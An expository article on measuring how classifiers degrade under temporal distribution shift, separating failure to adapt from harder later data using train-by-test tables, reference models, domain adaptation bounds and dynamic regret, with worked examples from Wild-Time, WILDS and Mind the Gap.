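# Telling failure to adapt from harder data when a model's accuracy falls over time

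## Temporal distribution shift and how it is usually scored

Temporal distribution shift is a change over time in the data that a machine-learning model faces. The models discussed here are mostly classifiers. Developers train a classifier on examples that pair an input, such as a photograph, with the correct label, such as what the photograph shows. Training adjusts the model so that its labels match the correct ones. The model is then used on inputs that arrive later. Developers usually estimate how well it will do by testing it on examples set aside from the original collection. This method assumes that later inputs will statistically resemble the earlier ones, but over months or decades they often cease to. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model that estimated flu incidence from internet searches, which performed remarkably well in 2008 but estimated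 double the true incidence in 2013.

### Three forms of shift

A model's data has a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of each combination of input X and label Y. A temporal distribution shift is any change in that distribution from one period to another. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) follows the usual terminology and distinguishes three forms of shift.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of a label given an input, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, a plant-identification app trained on blurred photographs might start receiving sharp ones from newer phones, but a photograph of a rose should still be labelled "rose".

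Label shift is a change in P(Y), the proportions of the labels. Flu is common among a doctor's coughing patients in January and rare in July. A model trained on winter patients will diagnose flu too often in summer because it learned the winter rate, even though flu causes the same symptoms all year.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X) itself, so that the same input deserves a different label. Diners who would have called a ten-dollar restaurant meal expensive in 1970 would call it cheap today. Yao and colleagues give an example from research papers: the phrase "neural network attack" once pointed to the computer-security category and later, increasingly, to machine learning. (Some writers use "concept drift" more loosely, for any change in the joint distribution that affects a model's predictions.)

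The three kinds of shift usually occur together in real data. Over a decade, for example, how people dress may change along with who appears in the photographs and which clothes go with which label.

### Fixed models and updating learners

Developers can leave a model unchanged after training (a fixed model) or keep training it as new data come in (an updating learner). The question for a fixed model is how stale it becomes, while an updating learner can also be judged on how well it uses the new examples. The word "adapt" applies differently to the two cases, because only the updating learner has received new data that it could adapt to.

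Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, compared a fixed language model with an updated one on a news-summarization task. They trained the first once, on data from January 2012, and updated the second every month, then tested both on news from March 2012 onward. The fixed model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was about 30% higher than the updated model's, and the gap widened over time.

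### The train-by-test table

Let A(t, τ) be the accuracy, on data from period τ, of a model trained on data from period t or, in some studies, on data up to and including period t. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) uses this notation. With several periods, the values form the train-by-test table, which has one row per training period and one column per test period. The numbers below are invented.

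| Training period | Test: period 1 | Test: period 2 | Test: period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 90% | 82% | 72% |
| Period 2 | 86% | 88% | 78% |
| Period 3 | 80% | 84% | 84% |

The diagonal cells show in-distribution accuracy, each model's score on its own period. Developers must hold back some examples from that period during training, since a model could otherwise score well by memorizing them. The cells to the right of the diagonal show out-of-distribution accuracy, the model's score on periods after training.

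The model from period 1 has an in-distribution accuracy of 90% and an out-of-distribution accuracy of 77%, the mean of 82% in period 2 and 72% in period 3. Its raw decline, A(t, t) minus A(t, τ), is 8 points by period 2 and 18 points by period 3. Both declines compare accuracies within a single row, so the model stays the same while the test data change.

Studies often reduce the whole table to one number, and the result depends on the method. Holzinger and Colletti subtract the average of all the cells to the right of the diagonal from the average of the diagonal. Here that gives 87.3 minus 77.3, a decay of 10 points. Averaging the three raw declines in the table (8, 18 and 10) gives 12 instead. The results differ because the diagonal average includes the 84% of the period-3 model, which has no later test period, and counts the 90% once, while averaging the declines counts it twice.

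### The Wild-Time benchmark

Researchers have usually compared methods for handling temporal shift on Wild-Time, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues at Stanford assembled from five existing datasets. They wanted data in which the shift was natural and gradual and performance dropped substantially from training years to test years. They left out a weather dataset because a model trained on earlier months scored 46.08% on the later ones, only slightly below the 47.56% of a model trained on all months. They also left out a drug-discovery dataset because its drop was too sudden. Because Wild-Time was built from cases in which accuracy falls, it cannot show how common such falls are.

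The best-known dataset for temporal distribution shift is Yearbook. Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) collected its portraits for *A Century of Portraits*, a study of historical change. They downloaded 949 scanned American high-school yearbooks, found 154,976 portraits of graduating students, and kept the 37,921 that faced the camera. A classifier sorted these into male and female, and crowd workers settled the difficult cases. By measuring the curvature of lips, for example, the team found that smiles spread rapidly from the 1900s to the 1950s and that women smiled more than men throughout. Women's hair changed from finger waves in the 1930s to bobs and flips in the 1960s and long straight hair in the 2000s, while the suit remained the default for men.

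Yao and colleagues used the collection for a prediction task, labeling each portrait male or female. They dropped the years before 1930, which had few portraits, leaving 37,189 from 1930 to 2013, and shrank each to 32 by 32 pixels. Iovine and colleagues attribute the shift in the dataset mainly to changes in the inputs, while Holzinger and Colletti find the loss of accuracy consistent with a combination of covariate shift and concept drift.

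FMoW-Time, the other image dataset, consists of 141,696 satellite photographs taken between 2002 and 2017, drawn from the Functional Map of the World collection. The task is to classify each image into one of 62 categories of building or land use, such as a park or a residential area. The images change over time because of construction, other human activity, environmental change and new sensors. Even without these changes, the task is harder than Yearbook's, because a random guess among 62 categories is almost always wrong, while a guess between two labels is right about half the time. The number of images also varies widely by year, with about 2,600 from 2008 and nearly 28,000 from 2012.

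The remaining three datasets contain medical records or text instead of images. MIMIC-IV contains hospital records from 2008 to 2019, dated only to within three years to protect patients. One task is to predict from diagnosis and treatment codes whether a patient will return within 15 days, and the other is to predict from the same codes whether the patient will die in hospital. HuffPost contains headlines from 2012 to 2018, and the model must assign each to one of 11 news sections. The last dataset covers about two million research preprints from 2007 to 2022, and the model must assign each to one of 172 subject categories from its title alone.

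### Two protocols

Wild-Time has two scoring methods. The primary one, Eval-Fix, splits the timeline once, training the model on everything before the split and testing it on everything after. It reports the average score over the later periods and the score in the worst of them. In the invented table, a split after period 1 gives an average of 77% and a worst-period score of 72%. The split for Yearbook is at 1970. For FMoW-Time, the paper's main text and appendix give different years, but the image counts fit training on 2002 to 2012 and testing on 2013 to 2017.

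For each dataset, Yao and colleagues tried splits ranging from 40% training and 60% test to 80% and 20%, ran ordinary training on each, and selected the one with the largest gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. That suits a benchmark meant to give new methods something to improve on, but it puts the published gaps at the upper end of what these datasets would show.

Eval-Stream imitates a team that updates its model regularly. At every time step the model trains on the newest data and then faces the next K steps, where K is ten years for Yearbook and six for FMoW-Time. The average score is the mean over all these tests:

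Average = (1 / (T × K)) × Σₜ Σₖ A(t, t + k), where t runs over the T time steps and k runs from 1 to K.

Eval-Stream averages the band of cells just to the right of the table's diagonal. With K = 1, the score for the invented numbers is the mean of 82% and 78%, or 80%. The learner keeps updating, but each test uses data from after its latest update, so Eval-Stream measures how accurate a series of snapshots is on data from the near future.

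### The 2022 results

The Eval-Fix scores below are for ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on the training examples and ignores their dates. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Task | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 97.99% | 79.50% | 18.49 |
| FMoW-Time | 58.07% | 54.07% | 4.00 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.00% | 61.33% | 11.67 |
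| Death in hospital | 90.89% | 72.89% | 18.00 |
| HuffPost headlines | 79.40% | 70.42% | 8.98 |
| Preprint titles | 53.78% | 45.94% | 7.84 |

(For death in hospital the measure is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. Guessing gives 50%.)

The six differences in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% when each is expressed as a share of its in-distribution score. Both are below the 20% average drop reported in the paper's abstract, which has become the headline figure. Only Yearbook and death in hospital come near 20% on either measure. Some of the per-dataset averages are also rather imprecise. The Yearbook out-of-distribution score had a standard deviation of 6.23 points over three training runs with different random seeds.

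Accuracy on Yearbook also did not fall steadily over time, so distance in time from the training data cannot alone explain how it changed. It dropped to 63.09% in the worst year, but the models did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, which were closer to the training data.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 methods, including several designed for changing data, and none consistently beat ordinary training, though some helped on particular tasks. On Yearbook, the best method, which averages a model's parameters over the course of training, reached 84.25% accuracy. Continuing to train on each year's data in turn raised accuracy on the preprints from 45.94% to 50.31% but lowered it on FMoW-Time from 54.07% to 44.25%.

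These results come from the small networks of 2022; the Yearbook model had four convolutional layers. The scores are dated, but researchers still use the datasets. In 2025, Madaan and colleagues used four of them to test whether a model's past parameters can predict its future ones, and found nothing that reliably beat using the most recent model. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested a reweighting method on Yearbook, keeping the 1970 split. In 2026, Iovine and colleagues developed new metrics using Yearbook and FMoW-Time.

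Holzinger and Colletti revisited Yearbook in July 2026 with 21 image models and a full train-by-test table. Their strongest convolutional networks averaged about 92.8% accuracy in distribution and about 79% on later years. A small network with no built-in assumptions about images lost only 7.1 points, about half as much, but its in-distribution accuracy was just 69.3%. A model with a small decline may therefore have had low accuracy from the start.

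### What the gap leaves open

Iovine and colleagues observe that researchers have widely read such gaps as evidence that models fail to adapt, but they dispute this reading. Whether it holds depends on what the in-distribution score measures. Yao and colleagues computed that score on a held-out tenth of the examples from the training years (a fifth for the hospital tasks). The 97.99% on Yearbook is therefore the model's accuracy on portraits from 1930 to 1970, and the 79.50% is its accuracy on portraits from the decades after. The later portraits may be harder for any model to classify, even one trained on more recent data.

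In an appendix, Yao and colleagues trained further models on examples from all years and concluded that difficult test data did not explain the gaps. But the two headline numbers, which are what most readers of a benchmark see, don't include this comparison, so they don't show how well a model trained on portraits from the 1980s would have classified portraits from that decade.

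## Why a fall in accuracy does not reveal its cause

The objection that Iovine and colleagues raise comes down to a subtraction. To find out what accuracy was achievable in the later period τ, a developer can train a second model of the same type on data from that period. This second model is the reference model, and its accuracy on its own period is A(τ, τ). Subtracting A(τ, τ) and adding it back splits the raw decline in two:

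A(t, t) − A(t, τ) = [A(t, t) − A(τ, τ)] + [A(τ, τ) − A(t, τ)]

raw decline = difficulty change + adaptation gap

The difficulty change compares two models, each tested on data from the period it was trained on, so it uses cells on the diagonal of the train-by-test table. The adaptation gap compares the same two models on the same test data, so it uses cells in one column. In the invented table above, the period-1 model's accuracy falls 18 points by period 3. The difficulty change accounts for 6 of those points (90% minus 84%) and the adaptation gap for the other 12 (84% minus 72%).

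The identity holds for any values because A(τ, τ) cancels out. For the same reason, the accuracy curve of a fixed model contains no information about A(τ, τ). A decline of 15 points could be 15 points of difficulty with no adaptation gap, 5 points of difficulty and a gap of 10, or a gap of 20 points on data that have become 5 points easier.

### Two streams with the same accuracy curve

In a small artificial example, the inputs are points spread evenly around a circle, and a straight line through the centre separates two classes. A random 5% of the labels are flipped to the wrong class. A model that has learned the line exactly, called the "old rule" below, scores 95%. No model can do better, because nothing about a point shows whether its label is flipped.

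In the rotating stream, the line turns by 30 degrees. The old and new lines classify points differently in two opposite 30-degree wedges, which cover 60 of the 360 degrees and so contain one sixth of the points. On the other five sixths, the old rule is still 95% accurate. Inside the wedges it picks the wrong class, so it matches the label only when the label is flipped, which happens 5% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 5/6 × 95% + 1/6 × 5% = 80%.

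In the noisy stream, the line between the classes stays where it was, and the share of flipped labels rises from 5% to 20%. The old rule still puts every point in the right class, but its measured accuracy also falls to 80%.

A developer who retrained after every drop would gain 15 points of accuracy in the rotating stream and nothing in the noisy stream. In the rotating stream, a reference model learns the new line and scores 95%, so the whole decline is adaptation gap. In the noisy stream, it learns the same line as the old rule and scores 80%, so the whole decline is difficulty change.

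The location of the errors would distinguish the two streams, but average accuracy does not record it. Most of the rotating stream's errors are in the wedges, while the noisy stream's errors are all around the circle. Watching the inputs would not help, since the points stay evenly spread in both streams.

A mixture of failure to adapt and harder data can give the same accuracy as failure to adapt alone. If the line between the classes turns by 22.5 degrees and 10% of labels are flipped, the old rule scores 80%. It also scores 80% if the line turns by 36 degrees and all the labels are correct, although a reference model would then reach 100%.

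Rising accuracy can be just as misleading. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped at first, so the old rule scores 80%, the best possible. Better record-keeping then cuts the flipped labels to 5%, while the line turns by 15 degrees. The old rule now scores 87.5%, but a reference model would score 95%, so the adaptation gap has grown from zero to 7.5 points.

### Measuring staleness when the noise changes too

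A reference model establishes how large the adaptation gap is, but it does not make gaps from different periods comparable. The circle example shows this when the line turns by 30 degrees and the share of flipped labels rises to 20% at the same time.

| Change | Old rule before | Old rule after | Reference after | Difficulty change | Adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line rotates | 95% | 80% | 95% | 0 points | 15 points |
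| Noise rises | 95% | 80% | 80% | 15 points | 0 points |
| Both | 95% | 70% | 80% | 15 points | 10 points |

The old rule misclassifies the same sixth of the circle whether or not the noise rises, yet the adaptation gap is 15 points in one case and 10 in the other. To see why, let "noise" be the share of flipped labels and d the share of points on which the old and new lines disagree. Where the lines agree, the old rule matches the label with probability 1 − noise. Where they disagree, it matches only a flipped label, with probability equal to the noise. So

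accuracy = (1 − d)(1 − noise) + d × noise

and subtracting one half, the accuracy of guessing, leaves a product:

accuracy − 0.5 = (0.5 − noise)(1 − 2d)

The first factor depends only on the noise and the second only on how far the old line is out of date. For the reference model d is zero, so its accuracy above guessing is 0.5 − noise. The adaptation gap is therefore 2d(0.5 − noise), which shrinks as noise rises. Dividing the old model's accuracy above guessing by the reference model's cancels the noise and leaves 1 − 2d. This quotient is the chance-corrected ratio. With the line turned by 30 degrees, the three measures behave as follows:

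| Flipped labels | Old rule | Reference | Difference | Plain ratio | Chance-corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 95% | 15 points | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 35% | 60% | 65% | 5 points | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The difference and the plain ratio make the old rule seem better adapted when the labels are noisier. As the noise nears 50%, both models' accuracies approach chance, so the difference approaches zero and the plain ratio approaches one. The chance-corrected ratio stays at two thirds as the noise rises.

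That constancy requires flips to be equally common everywhere on the circle. Suppose all the flips fall inside the two wedges, where they affect 30% of the labels, or 5% of the total. The reference model still scores 95%, but the old rule now scores 88.3%, because its errors in the wedges count as correct wherever the label was flipped. The chance-corrected ratio rises to 0.85, even though the old rule is still wrong about the same sixth of the points. On real data, where some kinds of example are more ambiguous than others, a change in this ratio may come from where the noise falls.

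The algebra also works for more than two classes. With C classes, and flipped labels spread evenly over the wrong ones, the ratio is 1 − dC/(C − 1), again with no noise term. But the ratio becomes harder to measure as the reference model's accuracy approaches chance. An error of one percentage point in the old rule's measured accuracy changes the ratio by about 0.02 when 5% of labels are flipped and by about 0.07 when 35% are.

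### Three meanings of "harder"

So far, the later data have been harder only because more of their labels are random. Iovine and colleagues also consider data intrinsically harder when the classes become less separable. A third cause, a shortage of good training examples, can produce the same fall in A(τ, τ). The three causes have different remedies, but the difficulty change combines their effects.

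Irreducible label noise limits every model's accuracy. If identical inputs carry different labels, a different architecture or more training data won't let a model reliably predict which label an input has. Cleaner labels or more informative inputs might help, but either would change the task.

How well the classes can be separated depends on the type of model. In the circle example with 5% noise, if the line stays where it was but a 60-degree arc in the middle of one half switches to the other class, the old rule is wrong about one sixth of the points and scores 80%, as before. This time retraining a straight-line model doesn't help, because no straight line can exceed 80% accuracy on the new classes. Measured against a retrained line, the entire 15-point decline is difficulty change. Measured against a more flexible model that could mark out the arc and reach 95%, the entire decline is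 adaptation gap. The data changed in the same way in both calculations, so an "intrinsic" difficulty estimated with one kind of model may be a limitation of that kind of model.

A shortage of training data weakens the reference model. In the rotating stream, suppose the developer has only a few labelled points from the new period, and the retrained line is 15 degrees away from the true one. The reference model then scores 87.5% instead of 95%. The calculation gives 7.5 points of difficulty change and 7.5 of adaptation gap, even though 95% is still achievable. With a worse reference model, the calculated adaptation gap could be zero or negative. Mislabelled training examples could also weaken the reference model, even if the test labels were perfect. Data shortage is a practical concern for FMoW-Time because the number of images varies from year to year.

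A small current sample may be most useful when combined with older data. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) studies classifiers trained to minimize a weighted average of the error on a small sample from the domain of interest and the error on a large sample from another domain. It derives an upper limit on the resulting error that, at the best weighting, is never worse than the limit for training on the small sample alone. In the paper's sentiment classification experiments, intermediate weightings also did better than using either sample alone or weighting all examples equally. A model trained only on data from period τ can therefore do worse than was achievable in period τ, even when the developer has trained it properly.

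### The joint error in domain adaptation theory

Ben-David and colleagues mainly asked when a classifier trained in one setting can work in another. The two settings, which they call the "source" and "target" domains, can be two time periods. Each domain consists of a distribution of inputs and a labelling function, which gives the probability that an input's label is positive, so labels can be noisy. The learner chooses a classifier h from a fixed class, such as all straight lines.

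Their result depends on the classifier h* with the lowest combined error on both domains. They call this combined error λ:

λ = (error of h* on the source) + (error of h* on the target)

Leaving out a term for the uncertainty of finite samples, the bound for any classifier h in the class is

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ × divergence + λ

Half the divergence is the largest possible difference between the two domains in how often a pair of classifiers disagree. It depends only on the inputs, so researchers can estimate it without labels. The proof of the bound uses the triangle inequality. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these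 inequalities gives the bound.

Ben-David and colleagues observe that when λ is large, no classifier does well in both domains, and training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good target classifier. But either failure to adapt or harder data can accompany a large λ. In both streams, λ is 25%. In the rotating stream, every line between the old and the new one has this combined error; the old line, for example, has 5% error before the change and 20% after. In the noisy stream, the unchanged line also has 5% error before and 20% after. The divergence is zero in both streams because the inputs never change. The bound therefore allows a target error of up to 30% in each, while the actual error is 20%.

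Subtracting the lowest error achievable in each period from λ does distinguish the two streams. In the rotating stream these errors are 5% and 5%, which leaves 15 points. In the noisy stream they are 5% and 20%, which leaves nothing. In both streams the remainder equals the adaptation gap. In general the remainder can be smaller than the gap. It cannot be larger if the old model has the lowest possible error on its own period, because the old model is one of the candidates for h*. But computing the remainder requires the lowest achievable error on the later period, which the accuracy curve does not show.

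*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) bounds the adaptation gap, expressed as the difference between the target error of a source-trained classifier and that of the best target classifier. This bound, too, depends on both the joint error and the divergence. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating the joint error usually takes at least some labelled target data. The divergence between the inputs is zero in both circle streams, and the survey notes that adaptation can fail even in that case.

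The λ term is partly a product of the method of proof. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes bounds that replace it with a cross-domain error, which is the error of one domain's labelling function when judged by the other's. An earlier theorem of Ben-David and colleagues has a similar term, the average difference between the two labelling functions. The functions differ by 0.9 on one sixth of the points in the rotating stream and by 0.15 everywhere in the noisy stream, so the average is 0.15 in both. Adding this to the old error of 5% gives an upper limit of 20%, which equals the actual error in both streams, so this bound does not distinguish them either.

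The theory assumes two classes and independent samples from each domain. Estimating the divergence from samples also requires a family of classifiers of limited complexity. The theory allows the labelling rule to change. It is meant to bound an old classifier's error, which does not require knowing the cause of that error.

### Dynamic regret in online learning

Online learning theory is closer to the problem of judging a learner that updates. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) studies a learner that must choose a point in each round before seeing that round's loss function. The usual score is static regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single choice in hindsight.

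Static regret is a poor measure when the best choice changes over time. Suppose the line in the rotating stream turns halfway through. A learner that keeps the old line throughout has an error of 5% in the first half and 20% in the second, for an average of 12.5%. No other fixed line does better, so the learner has no static regret, even though it never adapted to the change.

Dynamic regret replaces the single best choice with a sequence of choices. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, compare the learner with a "dynamic oracle", an imagined decision-maker who knows all the cost functions in advance and makes the best choice in every round:

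dynamic regret = Σₜ fₜ(xₜ) − Σₜ fₜ(xₜ*)

Here fₜ is the cost function in round t, xₜ is the learner's choice and xₜ* is the best choice for that round. If the cost is the expected error rate, the old rule's dynamic regret per round after the change is 15 points in the rotating stream, zero in the noisy stream and 10 points when both changes happen. These values are the same as the adaptation gaps, but they are measured against the theoretical optimum instead of a trained reference model. Dynamic regret separates the two causes, but like those gaps it shrinks when noise rises, so scores are not comparable across noise levels.

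How well a learner can do on this measure depends on how fast the world changes. Besbes and colleagues measure change by adding up, over all rounds, the largest difference at any point between consecutive cost functions. They call the limit on this total the variation budget. No learner can bring its worst-case average regret down to zero if the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but some can if it grows more slowly. One way to do so is to restart a standard algorithm at regular intervals. Longer intervals give the algorithm more data to learn from, while shorter ones let it follow changes sooner.

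The variation budget alone does not distinguish harder data from a moving target. Whether the line rotates by 30 degrees or the noise rises from 5% to 20%, the largest change in any given line's expected error is 15 points. Path length, the total distance that the comparison sequence moves, is 30 degrees for the sequence of best lines in the rotating stream and zero in the noisy one. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, trace this measure to Zinkevich. They prove that, over T rounds, a learner can keep its regret against any sequence of path length P to the order of √(T(1 + P)), and that no method can improve on this order in general.

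These guarantees assume that the costs are convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so that following the slope downhill leads to the best choice. They also assume a limit on how steep the costs are. Besbes and colleagues allow the learner's feedback to be noisy but require it to be correct on average. A neural network's error rate is not a convex function of its parameters, so the guarantees do not apply to the models in this field, although the definition of dynamic regret still does.

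Zhang and colleagues also warn against comparing a learner with the best choice in every round when the losses come from random samples. Even if the distribution never changes, the best choice for one sample can be far from the best choice overall, and a learner that tries to match it will overfit. In the circle example, suppose each round is a single labelled point, and the loss is 1 if the learner gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. The oracle can always pick a line that matches the label, even when the label is flipped, so its error is zero. A learner with the right line then has an average regret of 5% per round on the original data and 20% on the noisy stream, so harder data again look like a failure to adapt. Dynamic regret removes the effect of difficulty only if the oracle minimizes expected error. Outside artificial examples, nobody knows that minimum, so researchers have to estimate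 it by training a model on current data.

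## Comparing an old model with a current one on the same test data

The simplest way to estimate the adaptation gap is to keep the test data fixed and change only the date of the training data. The difference between the two models' scores is the estimate. There is rarely enough current data to train the current model properly, and researchers have dealt with the shortage in different ways.

### Where the comparison score should come from

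Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) argued in *WILDS* for keeping the test data the same when measuring how much a shift harms a model. WILDS is a benchmark of ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in some natural way, such as the hospital, camera, country or year. To show that such a shift harms a model, the team needed a score for the same kind of model without the shift, and they argued that this score should also come from the test distribution. Researchers commonly use accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution instead, as Wild-Time's headline figures do, but Koh and colleagues objected that this changes the test data too.

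Suppose a model that finds wheat heads, the grain-bearing tips of the plants, is trained on photographs of European fields and tested on photographs of North American ones. Farmers plant wheat more densely in some regions than in others, and tightly packed heads are harder to tell apart. If the North American fields are denser, the model will score lower on them than on European fields, but so will a model trained on North American fields. The drop in the first model's score would then overstate the harm done by the shift.

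Koh and colleagues describe five ways to get a comparison score. In the table, "old" means the training distribution and "new" means the test distribution.

| Setting | Trained on | Tested on | Same test distribution as the shifted score? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | New | New | Yes | Needs as many labelled new examples as there are old ones |
| Mixed-to-test | Old and new | New | Yes | The model has to fit both distributions, so it may fall short of what was achievable on the new one |
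| Train-to-train | Old | Old | No | The old examples may be easier |
| Average | Old | All groups together | No | The worst group may be harder than the average one |
| Random split | Random sample of everything | Random sample of everything | No | The random test sample may be easier than the new data |

In a test-to-test comparison, the reference model is trained only on data from the test distribution. Koh and colleagues did not use this comparison for any of the ten datasets, because most of the examples in each belong to the training distribution. For four datasets they used mixed-to-test, typically replacing some of the old training examples with new ones, which kept the training set about the same size. Yao and colleagues made a similar comparison in the appendix to Wild-Time, using models trained on all years.

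Koh and colleagues relied on the train-to-train comparison for three datasets. They considered it adequate for two of them, photographs from 323 wildlife cameras and code from thousands of software repositories, because they had assigned the cameras and repositories to training or test at random. With so many in each set, neither set should be harder on average. A split by date cannot give the same assurance, because it does not assign periods at random.

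Koh and colleagues used the average setting for two datasets with many small groups. In one, a model must classify online comments as toxic or not, and each group consists of comments that mention a particular identity. Comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data, too few to train a good model on those alone. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that noisier labels could explain part of the gap between the average and the worst group, if human annotators disagree more often about some groups. They used the random split for a dataset of molecules, because the test set contained only one molecule of each structural type, which left nothing to train on.

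### Whether harder images explain the drop in WILDS

Koh and colleagues concluded that the lower scores after the shift were "not due to" intrinsically harder test sets. Their appendix contains the numbers needed to check this for two datasets.

The first dataset uses the same satellite photographs as FMoW-Time but splits them differently. The old model trained on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, and the test images date from 2016 to 2018. The mixed model trained on the same number of images, half from 2002 to 2013 and half from 2013 to 2018. The main score is the lowest accuracy among five world regions. The second dataset is the wheat photographs, which shift by location. The training fields are in Europe, and the test fields are in North America and Australia.

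In the table, the mixed model takes the place of the reference model. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction.

| Measure | Old model, old data | Mixed model, new data | Old model, new data | Difficulty change | Adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, average | 59.7% | 57.4% | 53.0% | 2.3 points | 4.4 points |
| Satellite, average in last test year | 59.7% | 54.3% | 48.1% | 5.4 points | 6.2 points |
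| Satellite, worst region | 58.3% | 48.6% | 32.3% | 9.7 points | 16.3 points |
| Wheat | 77.1% | 63.3% | 49.6% | 13.8 points | 13.7 points |

The adaptation gap accounts for about 63% of the worst-region decline. This agrees with the appendix, where Koh and colleagues attribute the drop "largely" to the shift, but it does not support the broader claim that harder data contribute nothing. In the last year of satellite images, the difficulty change is almost as large as the adaptation gap, and for wheat the two differ by no more than a tenth of a point.

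The basis for the broader claim is that one model can do well on both old and new data. The mixed satellite model averaged 59.0% on the old images, 0.7 points below the model trained on old images alone. This is good evidence that the two periods do not require conflicting rules, which in Ben-David and colleagues' terms means that the joint error is not much larger than it has to be. But one period can still be harder than the other even when a single model fits both. The mixed model's worst-region accuracy was 56.9% on the old images and 48.6% on the new ones.

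The mixed model probably somewhat overstates how hard the new data are. It had to fit both periods, and some of its newer images were taken before the test period began. A model trained on 76,863 images from 2016 to 2018 might have scored higher, which would reduce the difficulty change and increase the adaptation gap by the same amount. Koh and colleagues also chose the training settings that worked best under the shift and reused them for the comparison models, which they say makes the gaps slightly too small.

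The worst region changed between the two periods, which further complicates the worst-region scores. On the old images, Europe and Asia had the lowest accuracy, and Africa scored 69.1%. On the new images, Africa was far below the rest, at 32.3%. The old model's accuracy in Africa therefore fell by 36.8 points, more than the 26.0-point drop in the worst-region score. Koh and colleagues do not give the mixed model's accuracy for Africa, but it must be at least 48.6%, the model's accuracy in its worst region. The adaptation gap in Africa was therefore at least 16.3 points and the difficulty change at most 20.5, so either could have been larger.

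In the wheat photographs, the two quantities can vary quite differently from place to place. Koh and colleagues list scores for each photo session (one location, time and camera). In one session in Saskatoon, Canada, the European model scored 77.1% and the mixed model 78.3%, so training elsewhere lowered accuracy very little. In one session in Manhattan, Kansas, the European model scored 48.9% and the mixed model 73.3%. The European model was poorly suited to those fields, which were not especially hard. A session in Maricopa, Arizona, combined a poorly suited model with harder photographs. The European model scored 17.9% and even the mixed model reached only 48.9%, which Koh and colleagues attribute to strong contrast in the photographs and wheat heads hidden under leaves. New training data would have brought the Kansas session close to the best scores in the dataset but left Maricopa well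 below them, a difference that can't be seen from the European model's scores alone.

### Old and current language models

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. This needs no human labels, because the text itself contains the next word. The DeepMind team used three collections of dated documents: WMT, a public set of news articles from 2007 to 2019; CustomNews, a much larger set of news from 1969 to 2019 that the team compiled; and scientific abstracts from 1986 to 2019. From each they drew 24,000 test documents, 1,000 for every month of 2018 and 2019.

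For each collection, they trained two models with the same architecture and 287 million parameters each. They trained the "time-stratified" model on all documents up to September 2017. For the "control" model, they started from the end of 2019 and added documents in reverse order of date, leaving out the test documents, until the training set was the same size as the time-stratified one. Each month of the test period contributed the same number of documents to the control set.

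They scored the models by perplexity. If a text has N words and the model gives word i the probability pᵢ, based on the words before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σᵢ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so a lower perplexity is better.

Lazaridou and colleagues warn against following one model's perplexity from month to month. Some months have longer documents, which lead to higher perplexity, so the score can rise even if the model has not become more outdated. They therefore compared the old model with the control within each month. Suppose the control has a perplexity of 20 in one month and the old model 22. If the next month's harder documents raise both by a quarter, to 25 and 27.5, the old model's perplexity rises by 5.5 but is still 10% above the control's. The logarithm of perplexity is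 the average loss per word, so the ratio of the two perplexities depends only on the difference between the models' losses, and anything that adds the same amount to both losses cancels out. If the harder documents raise the old model's loss more, for instance because they contain more new names, the ratio increases, but that increase does reflect staleness.

| Collection | Control's training documents from 2018–2019 | Control perplexity | Old model perplexity | Increase |
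|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.34% |
| Scientific abstracts | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.90% |
| CustomNews | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.04% |

The gap between the models also widened over the 24 test months in all three collections. This is stronger evidence of staleness than the averages. A fixed difference between the two training sets could produce a constant gap, but it would not make the gap grow as the test documents moved further from September 2017. The control's training set had equal numbers of documents from every test month, so a better fit to the later months is also unlikely to explain the widening.

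### What a partly current control measures

The second column of the table affects how to interpret the size of the gap. In the WMT experiment, 93.7% of the control's training documents came from before 2018, and nearly all of those were also in the old model's training set. The experiment therefore measured the effect of replacing a small share of old documents with new ones. A model trained on the same amount of text from 2018 and 2019 alone might have predicted the test documents better, in which case 6.34% understates how far the old model was from what was achievable. The collection didn't contain that much text from those years, and a model trained only on the available 6.3% might well have done worse than the control because it would have had far less to learn from.

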